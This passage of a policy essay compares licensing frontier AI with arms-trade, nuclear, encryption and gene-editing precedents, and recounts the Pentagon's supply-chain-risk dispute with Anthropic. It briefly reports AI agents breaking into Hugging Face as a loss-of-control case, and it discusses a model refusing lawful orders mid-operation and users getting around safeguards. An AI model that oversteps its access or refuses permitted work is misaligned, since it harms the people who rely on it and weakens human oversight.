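In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) finds that non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. Governments protect information through secrecy rules and patents, but effective controls usually concentrate on physical things, which for frontier AI are the chips and data centres. This supports licensing large computing facilities, as the 1954 Act did with reactors, and counts against relying on an export licence for the model itself.

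Civil and military work can share a data centre. Edwards reported in *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity* (2026) that SpaceX was in talks in July 2026 to supply the Pentagon with data centre capacity for running AI models. A model can also serve both purposes, helping with a school essay in one conversation and an attack on a computer network in the next. The Munitions List separates military articles from civil ones, but officials cannot classify a general-purpose model as only one or the other. They would have to control particular functions or customers instead.

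A developer can keep more control over its product after release than an arms maker could. Vickers could not recall a gun after shipping it. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A licence could require developers to keep this ability for the most dangerous models, which would rule out publishing those models' parameters.

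AI also changes faster than most weapons did. The reasoning that led the Nye Committee's majority to leave aircraft to private companies would therefore support keeping frontier AI in private hands under strict control. This makes the senators' proposal to nationalise much of the arms industry a poor precedent for nationalising AI developers.

### The danger

The campaigners of the 1930s accused arms makers of wanting war for the orders it brought. Frontier developers can sell their products without a war, and their critics instead accuse them of moving too fast, letting customers misuse their models, and building systems they may not be able to control. A licence deals with each of these dangers differently.

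Misuse is the AI risk most like the problem of the arms trade. An official considering an export licence asks who the buyer is and what the goods are for, and a developer can ask the same before giving a customer access to a dangerous function. OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber functions work in a similar way. But the British government issued only 169 arms export licences in six months of the 1930s, while users send a popular model many millions of requests a day. Nobody could license each request, so the conditions would have to cover whole groups of customers and kinds of use.

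Loss of control has no real counterpart in the arms trade. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no buyer, shipment or release, so an official who licensed sales would have had nothing to examine. A reactor licence is a better model because it covers how the operator runs the plant, including the risk of an accident.

Haste is the hardest problem for a licence to fix. If one developer has to wait for approval and its rivals do not, the licence changes who is first but does not slow the race. In the model of two rivals discussed earlier, each developer deploys because it expects the other to. A licensing rule therefore has to bind every serious competitor. In the arms trade, by contrast, refusing an export licence can prevent a particular shipment even if other countries license theirs.

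The older accusation could one day fit some AI companies. Tradewinds now asks for products that make American forces more lethal and for AI agents that help select targets. Under the Biden administration, it also asked for products that promoted responsible use of AI. A company that earned most of its money from military sales would gain from larger military budgets, as Lloyd George said investors in arms companies did. Frontier developers do not currently depend on military sales.

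### The state as customer and as regulator

Control over private companies also gives officials power they can misuse. The clearest test so far is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began over contract terms.

Anthropic says it has supported American forces since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February 2026 that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he signed the formal decision on 3 March.

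The two sides disagreed over how broadly the designation applied. According to Anthropic, Hegseth implied that anyone who did business with the military would have to stop doing business with the company. That would have forced Google, which works for the Pentagon and supplies Anthropic with computing power, to choose between them. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter Anthropic received covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, which would leave the vast majority of its customers unaffected.

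The Pentagon argued that Claude might be unreliable because Anthropic builds restrictions into it and could alter it to refuse work the contract allowed. An army can't depend on a system that may refuse an order in the middle of an operation. The terms would also have given a private company a veto over some lawful operations. A gun maker has no such veto after delivery, so the problem comes from the nature of the product.

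Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions, had misused a national security law, and had avoided the normal process for cancelling a contract. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another developer, but the designation also restricted what defence contractors could buy.

Anthropic challenged two designations in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company and had no basis for believing it would sabotage its model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

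The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor which openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for it, while other federal agencies can still buy it.

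On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before formally making it, and argued that he had found the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

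On 18 November the government urged the court to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, so the September ruling may well stand.

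For licensing, the most troubling part of the dispute is that officials treated a safeguard as a defect. Three months after Hegseth's decision, another department restricted two of Anthropic's models because it feared that users could get around their safeguards. The same government was demanding weaker restrictions as a customer and stronger ones as a regulator. These positions can be consistent, since the first concerned limits on the Pentagon and the second hostile users. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon had also sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI.

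The former officials warned that no company can promise to develop its products safely if the Pentagon may blacklist it over any safeguard it dislikes. A licence would make this worse if the same department both bought models and decided which ones developers could release. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. Yet the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, decides which models count as covered under Trump's June order, and the Secure AI Act would have it test models before release. An independent civilian agency would be a safer choice, and it could still ask the NSA for technical advice.

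### What carries over

Like most of the companies that the Nye Committee investigated, frontier developers do both civil and military work, so their reported military profits depend on how they divide shared costs. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion to train a model that earns $40 billion, of which $200 million comes from the Pentagon. If it divides the training cost by revenue, the military contract bears $50 million. If it claims that a twentieth of the training was for military purposes, the contract bears $500 million and shows a large loss. An auditor would find it hard to prove either figure wrong, because the same training produces the abilities that every customer uses.

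AI developers also help write the rules that bind them, as arms makers did. Du Pont's representatives attended a Commerce Department meeting before the 1925 arms conference, and three AI developers saw and commented on the government's secret release framework in 2026. But the Nye Committee found no munitions company that had helped a proposal to limit arms, whereas the heads of several AI companies have publicly asked for regulation. Some of what they ask for would suit them. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would require a judge's order to stop a model. Still, their support makes it harder to describe the whole industry as opposed to control.

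The government depends on private expertise, perhaps more than it did in the 1930s. The armed services made many of their own weapons then, so officials knew something about the work. Today the government has no frontier developer of its own, and Anthropic has promised to lend officials staff and computing power for testing. This is a reason to build public expertise before Congress creates a licence, because an agency that relies on applicants to explain their products will struggle to refuse them a licence.

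The Pentagon depends less on any one AI company than a navy does on a shipbuilder. As of September, it expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after the designation, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A navy would need much longer to replace a shipbuilder. But the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model because of its cyber abilities, so the alternatives may not have been as good at everything.

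Opponents of restraint cited foreign rivals in both periods. Sir Maurice Hankey told the Royal Commission that abolishing private arms manufacture would end in disaster, and opponents of licensing AI developers now say it would help China. Hankey was right that Britain would soon need a great many weapons. But that didn't mean private manufacture had to continue without closer control, since in 1939 the government set up the Ministry of Supply, which he had opposed. The 17 former officials made the opposite use of competition with China, arguing that it was a reason for the Pentagon not to drive away a developer with strict safeguards. Anyone who cites a rival should have to show how much a particular rule would slow American companies and whether the rival could take advantage of the delay.

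### Nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering

Arms makers are only one possible precedent. Vermeer compares AI with four other technologies and concludes that none is a perfect match, because AI can be expensive or cheap to build, and dangerous or harmless. For AI with few risks, he points to the Internet, which the American government funded and then largely left to private bodies. The other three technologies are more relevant to licensing.

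Nuclear technology is the most common comparison, and Sam Altman has suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, including South Africa, which gave its weapons up. The agency spread civil nuclear technology while governments monitored the materials that could go into a bomb. Vermeer thinks a similar system could suit AI that threatens widespread harm, costs a great deal to build and needs physical equipment that inspectors can monitor.

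Non-proliferation fits AI badly in other ways. It limits who possesses a technology, which works for nuclear weapons because bomb material is scarce and hard to make. Chips are much more common than enriched uranium and have many ordinary uses. Once a developer publishes a model, other countries can use it without the developer's chips or permission. There is also no agreed point at which a model becomes too dangerous to share, whereas it is fairly clear whether a state has a nuclear weapon. Most countries could give up the bomb without losing much of economic value, which is not true of AI. These objections are very strong against trying to keep capable AI in a few countries for decades, but weaker against inspecting the largest data centres, because a government can do that without deciding who may own what they produce.

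The history of encryption is a warning for officials who want to control AI through export law. In the 1970s the National Security Agency tried to stop public funding for research on codes, then used ITAR to limit the spread of the results. It had more success after 1979, when it began discussing its concerns openly with universities and they agreed on limited review. That agreement broke down over the next two decades as banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption and felt excluded from the decisions.

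The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the foreign users who worried the government most could still get it. American software companies lost sales. To satisfy the rules, engineers also built deliberately weak encryption into technical standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding the resulting flaws in a radio system that public safety organisations use.

Writing an encryption program took only a few skilled people and ordinary computers, while training a frontier model takes billions of dollars of equipment. The encryption precedent is therefore a poor guide to licensing a training run, but a much better one to what happens after a developer publishes a model's parameters. It suggests that a rule that weakens a product for foreigners can also make Americans less safe.

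Scientists voluntarily paused some genetic engineering research in the 1970s. Researchers had learned to combine DNA from different organisms early in the decade, and feared that altered microbes might cause cancer. They agreed to suspend certain experiments, and laboratories in universities and industry all complied. In 1975, about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the experiments. No company was yet selling a medicine produced this way, which must have made the pause easier to accept.

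A later attempt at restraint failed. After a more precise gene-editing method appeared, scientists called for a halt to heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. His work violated China's rules, and other researchers had known about it and did not stop it. After the children were born, a court sentenced him to three years in prison.
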